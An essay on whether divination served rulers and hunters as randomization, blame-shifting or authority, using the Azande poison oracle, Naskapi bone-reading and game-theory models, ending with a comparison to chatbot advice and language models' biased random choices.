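# What divination did for rulers besides inform them, and whether AI advice does the same

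## Divination and what it means to explain it by its effects

Divination is the practice of getting answers to questions from signs, chance events or spirits. A diviner carries out the procedure or reads its result. Diviners have thrown shells and pieces of ivory, watched birds and stars, inspected the organs of sacrificed animals, interpreted dreams and spoken in trance. Clients have asked them about illness, adultery and where to build a house, and kings and generals have asked them about wars.

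Many of the peoples who practised divination drew no line between natural and supernatural events, so the usual dictionary definition, which relies on the word "supernatural", fits them poorly. The anthropologist Ze Hong (2025), in *Divination*, gives two definitions instead. In the narrow sense, divination is a systematic ritual for interpreting signs or patterns that people believe to involve a divine agent. In the broad sense, it is any cultural practice for obtaining information that looks implausible by contemporary scientific standards. Only the broad definition covers tarot cards, palm reading and the Yijing, an ancient Chinese system for reading numbers, because they need no god. It is also more useful for a study of rulers, since it includes both the priest who spoke for a god and the astrologer who only calculated.

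Hong classifies a method as divination by its supposed mechanism, regardless of its accuracy. Some people in China predict a baby's sex by a calculation from the mother's age and the month of conception, while others go by her food cravings. Neither method beats chance, but only the calculation counts as divination, because cravings could at least conceivably have a biological link to the baby's sex. This result is slightly odd, but it keeps the definition of divination separate from the question of how often it is right.

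Since antiquity, writers have recognized two main kinds of divination. In inspired divination, a god or spirit speaks through a person, as in visions, possession or the Greek oracles where a priestess answered on a god's behalf. In technical divination, someone reads signs. The Kalanga of Botswana, for example, throw four two-sided pieces of ivory, which can fall in sixteen ways, and the diviner works out what the throw means for the client. The anthropologist Diana Espírito Santo, in *Divination* (2019), traces the distinction to Cicero, who wrote a treatise on the subject in 44 BC, and adds that most forms arguably need both inspiration and skill. This mixture matters for any theory about chance because the diviner has a good deal of control over the interpretation, even if nobody controls how the ivory falls.

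### From a question to an action

The best-known consultation in the anthropological literature is that of the poison oracle of the Azande of central Africa, which E. E. Evans-Pritchard studied between 1926 and 1930. The operator gives a fowl a liquid made from a forest creeper and puts a question to the oracle. In a case that Hong quotes, the operator asked the oracle to kill the fowl if a man, X, had committed adultery. The fowl died. The operator then dosed a second fowl and asked the oracle to spare it if the guilty verdict was true. The second fowl lived, so the verdict stood. If both fowls had died or both had lived, the verdict would have been void.

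A valid verdict had the force of law. Espírito Santo notes that a man who wished to avenge a homicide could not act until the poison oracle had authorized him. The oracle's verdict on his suspicion depended on tests with two chickens.

The reversed question prevents a batch of poison that is too strong or too weak from deciding the case by itself, but chance can still decide it. Suppose the poison kills any given fowl with probability *p*, whatever X has done. A guilty verdict requires a death and then a survival, which has probability *p*(1 − *p*). An acquittal requires a survival and then a death, which has the same probability, so a verdict is equally likely to be guilt or innocence. When *p* is 0.5, 25% of consultations end in conviction, 25% end in acquittal and 50% are void. When *p* is 0.9, 9% end in conviction, 9% end in acquittal and 82% are void.

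### The puzzle and four proposed answers

An answer carries no information about an event if the event is equally likely whichever answer comes up. Such answers will still be right some of the time. For example, a random method of predicting a baby's sex is right in about half of births, and its users can remember the successes.

The claim has to be limited to the signs, because a diviner may know things from other sources. The anthropologist Victor Turner reported that diviners among the Ndembu of Zambia drew clues about local quarrels from their clients' responses, and worked towards a decision that most of the clients present already favoured. A verdict reached this way contains information about the group, but that information came from the clients, and the basket of figurines that the diviner shook added none.

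Generals in ancient China and ancient Greece divined repeatedly before battle, and advisers to the Neo-Assyrian kings counselled them from lists of omens in the sky. These procedures were expensive and were applied to decisions that could destroy a state, yet their results carried no information about the future. One explanation for why people used them anyway is that they believed they were getting information. Another, common among anthropologists since the mid-twentieth century, is that divination did something useful that had nothing to do with prediction.

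There are four main proposals about what that was. Divination may have randomized choices, as Omar Khayyam Moore argued in 1957 of Naskapi hunters in Labrador, who read the cracks in heated shoulder blades. It may have moved blame, because a leader who follows a spirit's order looks less responsible for the outcome than one who follows a private judgment. It may have brought rivals to one course of action, by giving them a recommendation that each could accept without giving in to another. And it may have lent authority to a decision or a ruler, by showing an audience the approval of a source that the audience respected. (Many writers also credit divination with easing anxiety, though that is a benefit to the person who asks and need not touch the decision at all.)

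### Effect, motive and persistence

Each of these proposals can mean three different things, and writers often shift from one meaning to another. For example, the sociologist George Park made an argument in 1963 about choosing the site of a house. The choice can determine whether a man stays near his kin or leaves them, so it can easily cause a family quarrel. In Hong's summary, Park held that the diviner's approval removes the personal element from the move and so prevents the dispute.

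The claim that people quarrel less when they consult a diviner is about an effect. A claim about motive would be that people went to the diviner to avoid quarrels, though they may only have wanted to know where the spirits would let them live. A claim about persistence would be that the custom lasted because it prevented quarrels. Any of these could be true while the others are false.

The difference between motive and effect is clearest where chance is involved. *Taming Chance*, a lecture on decisions by lot by the social theorist Jon Elster (1987), takes an example from Thomas Gataker, who wrote a book on lotteries in 1619. Two travellers who cannot agree on a road decide to follow the next bird that crosses their path. They can neither predict nor influence where the bird will go, so following it is like tossing a coin. A diviner's clients might follow the same bird down the same road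 because they believe a god sent it. The effect would be the same, but the clients would not be knowingly leaving the choice to chance, as Gataker's travellers do.

Elster thinks such decisions are rare because people hate to admit that reasons cannot settle a choice. He writes, "Rather than accept the limits of reason we prefer the rituals of reason". If he is right, a ritual whose users believe it gives them reasons could randomize choices where people would not accept an open coin toss. The ritual would then work partly because its users did not intend to randomize, but this would not yet explain why it lasted.

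Persistence is the hardest of the three to establish, and long survival is poor evidence of benefit. Doctors in Europe and elsewhere bled their patients for centuries, though the treatment generally did little good and often did harm. Hong cites the suggestion that bloodletting survived because the idea of drawing something bad out of the body is intuitively attractive. Divination could also have lasted simply because people found it plausible, whatever it did for hunters or kings.

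The sociologists Castro Araújo and Restrepo Ochoa (2025) distinguish role functions from proper functions in *How to Make a Functionalist Argument*. A role function is what a thing does in some setting, and it helps explain how that setting works. A proper function is an effect that explains why the thing is there. A knife used to tighten a screw has the role function of a screwdriver, but turning screws doesn't explain why knives exist. Much of the literature on divination shows, at best, that an oracle could have a particular role function.

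### Elster's conditions

A functional explanation explains a practice by its useful effects. Robert Merton popularized this kind of explanation in sociology. He distinguished a practice's manifest functions, which its participants intend and recognize, from its latent functions, which they do not. His example was the rain ceremonies of the Hopi in the American Southwest. The ceremonies cannot make rain, so Merton sought to explain their survival by a latent function, the strengthening of ties within the group. The functional explanation of divination uses the same reasoning.

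Castro Araújo and Restrepo Ochoa reproduce a version of Elster's test for such arguments, in which a practice X is explained by its function F for a group Z only if it meets five conditions. Explaining divination this way would require separate evidence for each condition.

1. *F is an effect of X.* The evidence would be a comparison of similar decisions made with and without divination. For house sites, that means counting the quarrels in both.
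2. *F is beneficial for Z.* Here the evidence has to name the group, since a verdict that shields a chief from blame may be bad for everyone who wanted to hold the chief to account.
3. *The people who carry out X do not intend F.* What diviners and clients said about their aims helps, but what they did when two aims pulled apart helps more. A general who only wants to hearten his troops has no reason to repeat a sacrifice once the omens are good.
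4. *The members of Z do not recognize F, or at least do not see that X causes it.* Interviews and chronicles can bear on this. If participants remark that the oracle keeps the peace, the condition fails.
5. *F maintains X through a feedback loop that passes through Z.* This takes a history in which the practice spread or survived where it brought the benefit and faded where it did not, together with an account of how the benefit led people to keep divining.

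Elster thinks most functional explanations fail because the people who offer them assume the feedback loop without demonstrating it. For Park's house sites, the loop might be that villages that consulted diviners quarrelled less, so fewer of them broke up, and more children therefore grew up where the custom was normal. Each of these steps is a factual claim, and a story about how useful the custom was is not evidence for any of them.

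The requirements that nobody intend or recognize the benefit are more doubtful. Castro Araújo and Restrepo Ochoa call them an "enormous mistake". They argue that very few recurrent practices have effects that every participant fails to notice, and that a theorist who insists on a hidden benefit is harder to prove wrong. The objection seems right for rulers in particular. A king might notice that an oracle quiets his nobles and keep funding it for that reason. Elster would classify this as intentional explanation, which is fair, but the benefit still accounts for the oracle's survival, through the king's decision. It seems better to investigate motive in each case than to require that the benefit be unintended and unrecognized.

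Both views require the feedback loop. Elster points out in *Explaining Social Behavior* that an act's consequences come too late to explain that act, but they can explain a recurrent pattern. He gives two main ways this can happen.

One is reinforcement, in which people repeat what has rewarded them, often without noticing. After the rewards stop, laboratory animals that were rewarded for only some presses of a lever keep pressing it longer than animals that were rewarded for every press. A yes-or-no oracle that is right by luck half the time also rewards its clients irregularly, and may keep them coming back for a similar reason. But the reward in that case is apparent accuracy, so reinforcement would explain why people kept coming back without appealing to the four functions.

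The other is selection, where the carriers of a practice outlast or outbreed the rest. Elster imagines 100 animals, of which 10 forage well and leave ten offspring each, while the other 90 leave five each. The good foragers make up 18% of the next generation and more than half by the fourth. If hunting bands inherited divination in the same way, and it doubled the number of successor bands, it would spread just as fast. With an edge of 5%, which is more believable for a ritual, it would need about 45 generations, or more than a thousand years, to go from a tenth of the bands to half, and every band would have to pass the custom on faithfully throughout. Imitation could speed this up, but only if neighbours could see which bands did better and copied the right habit.

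Biologists can assume that a trait has a function until someone shows otherwise, because natural selection operates on all organisms. In *Ulysses and the Sirens*, Elster argues that social scientists cannot make the same assumption, because societies have no comparable general mechanism. He accepts that functional explanations sometimes succeed, but whoever proposes one must prove it. For divination, this means that explanations based on randomizing, blame, agreement and authority each need separate proof.

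### Why the question arises for AI

Heads of government now consult chatbots, whose recommendations might also shift blame, settle a quarrel between ministers or justify a decision already made. By Hong's test, this is not divination, because a scientifically plausible process connects a language model's training text to its answers, even when they are wrong. Some anthropologists nevertheless use the word "divination" to criticize algorithmic prediction.

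This makes the other effects harder to isolate. Suppose a prime minister asks a chatbot whether to raise a tax, reads the answer to the cabinet, and the cabinet agrees. The ministers may have deferred to the machine, or they may have been persuaded by a good argument. Divination by poisoned fowl involves no argument, so any effect on the listeners must come from something else. To isolate such effects in AI advice, a researcher has to present the same words to one audience as a chatbot's and to another as a human adviser's.

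The same difficulty arises when a leader keeps consulting a chatbot, since useful answers are enough to explain why. It would be more telling if the leader kept consulting it in public about matters on which it added nothing to what the staff already knew.

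## How a random choice can serve a hunter or a ruler

Moore's claim that divination randomized choices is based on scapulimancy, in which Naskapi hunters read the marks on heated shoulder blades. The ethnographer Frank Speck reported that the practitioner saw rivers, lakes, trails, camps and animals in the marks, and that the direction of the burns mattered too. The hunters consulted the bone partly to learn which way to walk.

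The computer scientist Shallit, in *Randomized Algorithms in “Primitive” Cultures*, quotes the core of Moore's argument. Moore began by noting that a failed hunt could bring hunger or death. He then supposed that hunters and game react to each other. Hunters can fall into regular habits without noticing, and overhunted animals become wary and quick to flee. The cracks in a bone almost certainly have nothing to do with how past hunts went, so hunters who follow them break up their own pattern. Moore also thought that people could hardly do this without a table of random numbers or some similar device, because they are bad at behaving irregularly.

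Moore claimed only that the bones would introduce "a certain amount of irregularity". A simple game-theory model shows how much this irregularity could help, and when.

### A hunting game

Suppose a herd of caribou can graze in area A or area B, and hunters can reach only one area in a day. If the hunters and the herd are both at A, the hunters catch 6 animals. If both are at B, they catch 3, because the ground there is harder to hunt on. Otherwise they catch nothing.

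Hunters who always go to A will get nothing once the herd has learned to stay at B. Suppose instead that they go to A with probability *p*. They then average 6*p* animals if the herd is at A and 3(1 − *p*) if it is at B. A herd that has learned the hunters' habits, but cannot foresee the choice on a given day, will stand wherever it loses fewer animals. The hunters can therefore count only on the smaller of the two averages. Raising *p* increases one and reduces the other, so the smaller one is as large as possible when they are equal:

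6*p* = 3(1 − *p*), which gives *p* = 1/3.

Hunters who go to A one time in three and to B otherwise average 2 animals a day wherever the herd stands. Game theorists call a plan that sets the odds and leaves each choice to chance a mixed strategy. The hunters visit A, the richer area, less often because they kill twice as many animals when they find the herd there as when they find it at B. Half as many visits are therefore enough to make the two areas equally dangerous for the herd.

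A fair coin guarantees 1.5 animals, since the herd will stand at B. That is three quarters of the best guarantee, so the odds don't have to be perfect, but they can't be very wrong. A bone that sent the hunters to A nine times in ten would guarantee only 0.3 animals.

All this assumes that the herd responds to the hunters. If the herd ignores them and stands at A on 80% of days because the grazing is better there, hunters who always go to A average 4.8 animals and hunters who toss a coin average 2.7.

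A herd could also simply avoid whichever area the hunters visited last. Hunters who alternate between A and B would then find the herd every day.

| Hunters' rule | Herd learns the rule and avoids the hunters as well as it can | Herd is at A on 80% of days | Herd avoids the area hunted last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 0 | 4.8 | 0 |
| Alternate A and B | 0 | 2.7 | 4.5 |
| Fair coin | 1.5 | 2.7 | 2.25 |
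| A one time in three | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The last column is a problem for Moore's argument. The herd there does react to the hunters, yet randomizing costs them at least half of what they could have had. For chance to be the best policy, the prey has to react in a way that the hunters cannot work out and exploit. Wariness in overhunted animals does not obviously meet that condition, since hunters can deal with it by resting an area for a while. (Anthropologists also dispute whether the Naskapi hunted at random at all.)

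The argument looks stronger for war, because an enemy general can reason about his opponent's reasoning. In *Randomization of threats and promises*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1959) wrote that the purpose of randomizing in a game of pure conflict is to keep the adversary from knowing anything about how one makes up one's mind. A general choosing between two river crossings is in much the same position as the hunters. But the enemy must not learn the result, so an omen read in front of the whole army is useless for this purpose if a spy can report it in time.

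### Can people randomize without a device?

Moore's claim that people randomize badly has a good deal of support. Icard (2019), in *Why Be Random?*, reports that in most of the early experiments psychologists simply asked people to produce random sequences, and that the results had easily detectable patterns, such as too few long runs of the same choice. People also misjudge the sequences they see. Elster cites a guess by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky that, of all the patterns six coin tosses can produce, only heads-tails-tails-heads-tails-heads looks properly random to most people. That pattern has no run of three, but a fair coin tossed ten times gives a run of three or more about 83% of the time.

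In the hunting game, this mistake can lower the hunter's guaranteed yield. Suppose he chooses as if by a fair coin, except that he never goes to the same area three times running, because that would not feel random. On a third of days, he has just visited one area twice in a row, so his next move is certain. A herd that had learned this rule would escape on all of those days, and his guaranteed yield would fall from 1.5 to 1. It is doubtful that caribou could learn such a rule, but a human enemy with good records might.

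People choose more randomly when they have something to win. In experiments by Amnon Rapoport and David Budescu in 1992, pairs of participants played a competitive game for money without being asked to be random. Icard reports that their choices passed fairly strict statistical tests and avoided most of the usual patterns. In professional football, kickers and goalkeepers also appear to vary their directions unpredictably at penalty kicks, though neither has time to toss a coin.

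Even pigeons can do something similar. In a 1993 study by Armando Machado, pigeons pecked a left or a right key and got more food the more evenly they produced all the possible short sequences of a given length. When the sequences were one peck long, alternating was best, and the birds learned to do it. For two pecks, they learned left-left-right-right. For three pecks, the best pattern is eight pecks long, and none of the birds found it. Almost all ended up pecking in a way that the researchers could not distinguish from chance in their tests.

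So Moore overstated the need for a device. But the experiments tested single players over many quick rounds with immediate rewards, while a hunting party or a council of war makes fewer decisions and makes them by discussion. Its members have to give one another reasons, and a natural reason like "we found caribou there last week" can send hunters back to the same places, which is the regularity Moore had in mind. A bone might help such a group more than it would help a lone hunter.

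Devices meant to produce random choices can also fail to do so. In the American military draft lottery of 1940, officials drew from serial numbers running up to 9,000, and the first 2,400 draws included no number between 300 and 600. Elster cites a calculation that, if the numbers had been thoroughly mixed, the odds against this would have been more than 10⁴⁰ to one.

### The temptation to override the draw

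Even a perfect device helps only people who obey it. Suppose the hunters care about the yield they can count on. Before they heat the bone, their plan guarantees an average of 2. Once the marks point to B, the guarantee drops to 0, because the herd may be at A. They now have a reason to wish they could heat another bone. Zollman (2020), in *On the normative status of mixed strategies*, argues more generally that anyone who strictly prefers a gamble among actions to one of those actions will be disappointed when the gamble selects that action.

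A second draw changes the odds. Suppose the hunters' device selects A one time in three, but they draw once more whenever it selects B, because B is the poorer area. They will then go to A five times in nine, and their guaranteed yield will drop from 2 to 1.33, less than a fair coin would guarantee.

People can cheat at a random choice by reinterpreting the result. Elster points out that someone has to decide in advance which result stands for which action. If the reader of a bone can choose what a crack means after seeing it, the crack doesn't constrain the decision. Speck credited the "cunning and ingeniousness of the practitioner" for the reading of the marks, so the Naskapi procedure left at least some room for reinterpretation. Someone may also rig the event itself. In a story Elster retells, Darius and his rivals agreed that the Persian empire should go to the man whose horse neighed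 first at a certain place. Darius made sure that his horse had already been there with a mare.

A hunter who believes the bone shows where the game is has less reason to ask for another result than one who knows he is tossing a coin, so a false belief could be an advantage in this respect.

### Is it ever rational to choose at random?

Many decision theorists think that a rational person never needs to choose at random. They argue that if the hunters judge that the herd is at A with probability *q*, going to A is worth 6*q* on average and going to B is worth 3(1 − *q*). Choosing randomly between them is worth a weighted average of these two numbers, which cannot be higher than the larger one. If *q* is above 1/3 the hunters should go to A, and if it is below 1/3 they should go to B. If *q* is exactly 1/3, going to A, going to B and choosing at random are all equally good.

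The same problem arises in game theory. If the herd is at A one day in three, the hunters average 2 whatever they do. Zollman concludes that a player who expects the opponent to play the equilibrium has no positive reason to play it too.

Icard accepts the mathematics and asks which of its assumptions fail for real people. One is that they can sensibly estimate *q*. A penalty kicker has no time to reliably estimate where a clever goalkeeper will dive, but choosing a side at random gives an even chance of sending the ball the other way. Icard's rule is that if people have no chance to think further, and the best option they can see involves randomizing, they should take it. The rule is hard to deny, but it makes randomizing a substitute for better thinking.

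The other assumption is unlimited memory, and here Icard has the stronger case. Zollman gives a well-known example in which an absent-minded professor drives home past two identical barns and must turn after the second. Turning there is worth 3, turning after the first is worth 0, and missing both turns is worth 1. When the professor reaches a barn she can't remember whether she has already passed one. If she always turns she gets 0, and if she never turns she gets 1. If she turns with probability *p* at each barn, her average is

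3*p*(1 − *p*) + (1 − *p*)² = 1 + *p* − 2*p*²,

which is highest at *p* = 1/4, where it equals 9/8. Chance gives her some possibility of getting home directly, which no fixed rule can do. Yet the temptation to override returns even in this case. When a barn comes into view she can calculate a 3/7 chance that it is the second one, which makes turning at once worth 9/7, more than she expects from keeping to the plan.

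Chance can similarly help hunters who want to visit place A a third of the time but keep no tally. Counting visits on a notched stick would also give them the right proportion, but perhaps in an order the herd could learn.

Zollman's more damaging point is that a player in a contest needs the opponent to be uncertain, and the player's own uncertainty is at most a means to that. In 1949 the mathematicians Richard Bellman and David Blackwell analysed a simplified poker game in which a player with a losing card should sometimes bluff. The player can decide by tossing a coin, but bluffing on some card values and not on others is just as hard to predict, because the opponent cannot see the card. John Harsanyi later proved a much more general result. If each player's payoffs vary slightly from one occasion to the next, in ways the others cannot observe, every player can act on a definite preference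 and still look random to the others.

This weakens the case for using the bone. A hunt leader who chose A when his knee hurt and B when he wanted to visit a cousin might be just as unpredictable to caribou as one who read cracks. In Moore's account, hunters need a device only if their private reasons are too regular or lead them to choose A and B with badly wrong odds.

The dispute does show that randomizing most helps the player who is worse at guessing. Zollman recounts how the poker professional Annie Duke kept adjusting her play against Erik Seidel, who knew her game well and adjusted faster. She beat him after switching to a strategy designed to minimize her largest possible loss. A single match is weak evidence, but the reasoning is sound. A player who expects to be outguessed should make guessing pointless, while the better guesser would give up an advantage by doing so. An oracle's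 random answer would therefore be most useful to a ruler whose enemy was cleverer than he was.

Elster argues that when reasons don't settle a question, we might as well choose by lot, and even strict decision theorists allow this.

### A ruler and a bandit

Hunters and generals use chance to hide their next move. In *Irrationality*, the economist Karl Wärneryd models a different benefit of random choice. A bandit demands a ransom from the owner of a resource, and only the owner knows whether the resource is worth anything. If the owner refuses to pay, the bandit may attack, and he fights harder the more he believes there is something to take. Wärneryd finds that the owner would want a randomizing device to make the decision, and that this makes open conflict less likely. Leeson (2014), in *Oracles*, summarizes how this applies to politics. Rulers facing warlords who know little about them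 can use rituals, including oracles, to commit themselves to random choices.

A simpler game with invented numbers shows where the gain comes from. Half of all owners have goods worth 100, and the other half have nothing. The bandit demands a ransom of 36. Owners with nothing always refuse, while a rich owner who pays keeps 64. After a refusal, the bandit fights just hard enough that his chance of seizing the goods, if they exist, equals the probability he assigns to their existing.

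If rich owners refuse with probability *x*, a bandit who meets a refusal believes that there are goods with probability *x*/(1 + *x*), so a rich owner who refuses keeps 100/(1 + *x*) on average. If rich owners always paid, a refusal would convince the bandit that there was nothing to take, so any rich owner could refuse safely. If they always refused, they would keep only 50 on average. When owners decide for themselves, the only stable point is where refusing and paying are equally good, which happens when 100/(1 + *x*) = 64, so *x* is about 0.56. The rich owner then ends up with 64 on average, the same as if bluffing were impossible.

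If an oracle decides instead, and a rich owner must obey it, his average is 100*x*/(1 + *x*) + 64(1 − *x*), which is highest when *x* = 1/4. The bandit's belief, after a refusal, that the owner is rich then falls to 20%. A rich owner who refuses keeps 80 on average, and his overall average rises to 68. Refusals by rich and poor owners together fall from 78% of all demands to 62.5%.

The owner gains only if bound to obey the oracle. Whenever the oracle's answer is "pay", the owner keeps 64 by obeying but could expect 80 by refusing. If the owner refused more often for that reason, bandits would come to expect it and fight harder, and the owner's average would fall back to 64. The bandit therefore has to believe that the owner will obey. Wärneryd suggests that a religious belief can convince the bandit, if the owner sincerely holds it and other people can observe it.

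The hunters would gladly hide their whole method, but the owner needs to hide only whether there are goods. The owner wants the bandit to know that an oracle decides and roughly how often it leads to a refusal. Schelling pointed out that in games that mix conflict with common interest, a player often wants the other side to predict his conduct correctly. The argument that a mixture is only an average also fails here, because the bandit behaves differently when he knows that the owner has given up the choice. Icard and Zollman both allow that randomizing can be better in such cases.

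Wärneryd's result is theoretical, and one difficulty in applying it to actual oracles is that the odds have to be about right. In the invented game, an oracle that led to refusal half the time would still give the owner 65.3, but one that led to refusal three quarters of the time would give 58.9, which is worse than having no oracle. A ruler would need a way to match the oracle's odds to the ransom, or a good deal of luck.

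The other is ambiguity. Wärneryd notes that the classical oracles were notorious for opaque answers, and he suspects that the opacity was the point. His example is Croesus, the king of Lydia, who took a pronouncement from Delphi as encouragement to go to war, with disastrous results. But if a king can read an answer either way, the choice is still his, and a warlord who knew this would have little reason to think him bound by the oracle. The model fits much better with a procedure that gives a plain yes or no, such as the Azande's poisoned fowl.

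## Whether the answers of diviners and of AI systems are random in practice

Moore's game-theoretic account of the Naskapi holds only if hunters chose their direction by the bone fairly often, the readings had little to do with where they already wanted to go, and caribou could learn the hunters' habits. In a 1983 critique, Vollweiler and Sanchez argued that the hunters did not randomize, that people steered the readings by personal choice, and that caribou numbers did not follow human predation.

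### Who read the bones, and about what

The hunters asked the bones for directions, but people in the region also asked them about many other things. The Field Museum's catalogue entry *shoulder blade* lists questions about when to hunt, the weather, illness and personal matters. The entry draws on Speck's work among the Montagnais of Lake St. John, close relatives of the Naskapi. At Speck's request, an informant burned and read three blades, apparently from sheep, and saw approaching trouble in one, a return of good luck in another and money in the third. None of these readings gave a direction for hunting, though a demonstration for a visitor is weak evidence about real hunts.

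The anthropologist Tanner (2021) reports in *An Embarrassment of Riches* that any adult among the Iyuu and the Innu of Quebec and Labrador could perform divination rituals. (Innu is the present name for the Naskapi and the Montagnais.) But only a shaman could perform the "shaking tent", a public ceremony in which spirits entered a small tent. Outside Naskapi country, at the Maniwaki reserve in Quebec, a woman called Mackosi’kwe read bones for Speck before he travelled home in 1938. *Mackosi’kwe’s Baskets* says that she was skilled at reading prospects for hunting and travel, and that she read a deer's shoulder blade and then a hare's for him. If any adult could read a bone, the person reading it might well be one of the hunters, with his own view about where to go.

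It is harder to establish how much freedom the reader had. As Speck describes the readings, a reader's wishes could easily have influenced them. But hunters held the bone in an orientation fixed in advance, so they could not easily read a long crack to one side as pointing the opposite way. Some other hunting oracles plainly involved skill. In one, which the Field Museum's *beaver pelvis* entry describes, the hunter held a beaver's bone overhead and tried to put a finger into its hole without seeing it, and practice would presumably help.

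The hunters may have benefited from steering the reading of the bone. Tanner reports that they knew each species in detail and covered large areas on foot, always updating what they knew. A reader who had seen fresh tracks to the north, and then found a trail to the north in the bone, would have led the party to caribou more often than chance would. But that benefit would have come from using information, whereas Moore's theory is that divination helped by removing a pattern in their hunting.

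It is hard to tell from the hunters' own testimony which of these possibilities is true. Tanner found that hunters who killed an animal credited their good relationship with the animals, not their own skill. A hunter could therefore follow the tracks, sincerely thank the caribou for showing him the way, and give an ethnographer the impression that the ritual had determined where he hunted.

The benefit of a random bone also depends on how often it determined where hunters went. In the hunting game of the last section, a perfectly random bone guaranteed 2 animals a day. If hunters used it for only half their hunts and otherwise went to the richer area, or if the reader changed half the readings to favor that area, the guarantee would fall to 1. Naskapi hunters prized their autonomy, so some may have ignored readings they disliked.

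The Azande poison oracle comes closer to a true randomizing device, because a fowl either dies or lives. In a passage that Shallit quotes, Evans-Pritchard wrote that the dosed fowls recovered as often as they died. Yet the Azande frequently skipped the second test to save poison. If the poison killed 90% of fowls, a single test that took death as a sign of guilt would convict 90% of the accused, whereas the full procedure would convict and acquit equally often. The Azande also sometimes used one fowl to confirm two verdicts, so either both were confirmed or neither was. These answers depended on chance, but someone who knew the strength of the poison could have predicted many of them.

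### Whether caribou learn where people hunt

Tanner notes that many animals flee when hunters approach, and that hunters describe some encounters as a battle of wits. This does not yet support Moore's argument, because an animal can run from a hunter in plain view without knowing his habits. The argument requires the herd to avoid a valley because people hunted there last week, and to do so in a way the hunters cannot work out.

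Vollweiler and Sanchez's point about caribou numbers is indirectly relevant here. If people killed too few caribou to affect the size of the herds, most caribou would seldom have met a hunter and would have had little chance to learn about hunters.

Modern research on how hunting affects caribou herds comes from the Northwest Territories, far from Labrador, and the experts there disagree. The University of Alberta's *Caribou population decline not caused by over-harvesting by Indigenous groups* reports that Brenda Parlee's team analysed 13 years of government harvest data. Communities killed fewer caribou as the herds shrank, and the herds tended to grow and shrink in cycles of 40 to 70 years anyway. Territorial biologists argue that hunters with rifles, snowmobiles and GPS were at least keeping a herd from recovering. iNFOnews reports their estimate that Indigenous hunters took between 4,000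 and 6,000 animals a year, mostly cows, a figure Parlee calls speculative.

A clear answer to that dispute would not settle Moore's case, because the dispute is about how many caribou there are and his theory is about where they go. A herd can keep its numbers up and still abandon a valley after being hunted there once.

### Henrich's defence

The evolutionary anthropologist Joseph Henrich revived Moore's theory in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015). As the magazine Nautilus recounts his argument, common sense would take a hunter back to the place of his last kill, which caribou have learned to avoid, while reading a bone takes him somewhere else. Henrich calls the ritual a "crude randomizing device" that protected hunters from their biases. He adds that they may have been better off not understanding it, since a hunter who knew that the bone foretold nothing would probably have trusted his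 intuition again.

Henrich compares divination with bones to the processing of manioc, a root that contains cyanide. The Tukanoans of the Colombian Amazon scrape, grate and wash the root, boil the liquid, and leave the rest for two more days before baking it. Boiling alone removes the bitterness and prevents immediate sickness, so the later steps seem like a waste of time. But a family that skipped them would poison itself over years. People can follow a useful custom without knowing why it works.

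This makes Moore's theory more believable in principle, but it doesn't answer Vollweiler and Sanchez's objections. A chemist can measure how much cyanide each step removes, but the argument about the bones has no similar measurements of the points they disputed, which were where hunters went, how freely they read the marks and how the herd responded.

The example of the last kill is also not enough to support Henrich's argument. In the hunting game, when the herd avoided only the area hunted last, hunters did better by alternating between areas than by choosing at random. Choosing at random is better only if caribou would also learn to anticipate the alternation.

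### Bird omens and rice fields in Borneo

The anthropologist Michael Dove made a related argument about the Kantu', who grow rice in shifting forest plots in Indonesian Borneo. Kantu' households look and listen for certain birds when they choose a site, and an omen's meaning depends on the bird's species and call. Dove argued that the omens are unrelated to the conditions that decide a harvest, and that this is an advantage. Farmers left to their own judgment might crowd onto land where a neighbour did well last year, or assume that a place that has just flooded won't flood again soon. Following omens spreads their plots over different kinds of land.

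An invented example shows how much the spread can help. Ten households can each plant in the lowlands or on a hill. Floods ruin all the lowland plots in 20% of years, and droughts ruin all the hill plots in a different 20%. The households share food and need at least three crops between them to get through the year. If all ten copy the same successful farmer, they go hungry in 20% of years. If each follows its own omen, which favours either place equally often, they go hungry in only about 2% of years.

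The whole gain comes from sharing, since each household loses its crop one year in five wherever it plants. The benefit is therefore quite different from the one Moore proposed. Nobody is trying to outguess the farmers, so it does no harm if everyone can predict where they will plant, and the odds need not be exact.

The households need answers that are independent of one another. If the omen birds live mostly in one kind of forest, the omens might lead everybody to similar land. As with the caribou, a deliberate rule would do better than chance. Ten households that agreed to plant five plots in each place would always have at least five crops. An omen might still be easier to accept than an order to farm the worse land, but then part of its value would come from settling the argument.

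### What records would settle it

For the Naskapi, the most useful record would be a diary of hunts with and without a bone reading, noting what the hunters already knew, what the bone's reader saw, which way they went and what they killed. If there were four possible directions, hunters who followed a random bone would repeat their last direction 25% of the time, while hunters with a habit might repeat it 40% of the time. About 70 recorded hunts would usually distinguish these two rates. Tracking collars could show whether caribou avoided recently hunted places, and for how long.

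Researchers could also test the readers directly by showing the same burned bone to several people who had heard different reports of where the caribou were. The bone would be constraining the answer if they all saw a trail to the west, but not if each saw a trail towards the herd he had heard about.

A map of Kantu' plots over many years would show whether households that followed omens spread their plots out more than similar households that did not. Harvest records would show whether this prevented shortages.

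Until somebody has such data, Moore's theory is a coherent possibility with little direct support. Dove's is easier to believe, mainly because less has to be true for it to hold.

### Asking a language model for a random choice

Randomness is much easier to measure in AI answers than in diviners' answers, because a researcher can ask an AI system the same question thousands of times. A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and it picks each token by chance from a set of weighted possibilities. A setting called temperature makes the weights more or less even. The same question can therefore produce different answers.

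In practice, AI models often heavily favour some answers. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Lee and Kim (2026) asked a model for uniformly random choices, 200 times for each kind. It gave 42 in 78% of its picks from 1 to 100, 7 in 97% of its picks from 1 to 10, and heads in 85% of its coin tosses. When they told it not to pick 42, it gave 37 in 52% of its answers. Five other model families also had favourite numbers between 1 and 100, which were 73, 47, 53, 42 and 1.

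The bias seems to come at least partly from the later training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026) found that models choose numbers more evenly before this training, while the finished assistants avoid the first number, the last number and round numbers. People have similar habits, and Coronado-Blázquez (2025) notes in *Deterministic or probabilistic?* that they perceive prime numbers as more random than others. The assistants may have learned these habits from human examples, but the companies do not publish their training data, so outsiders cannot check.

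The bias also changes with the language of the question. *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) reports that GPT 5.1's coin tosses split 54 to 46 in Chinese but were highly skewed in French and Spanish.

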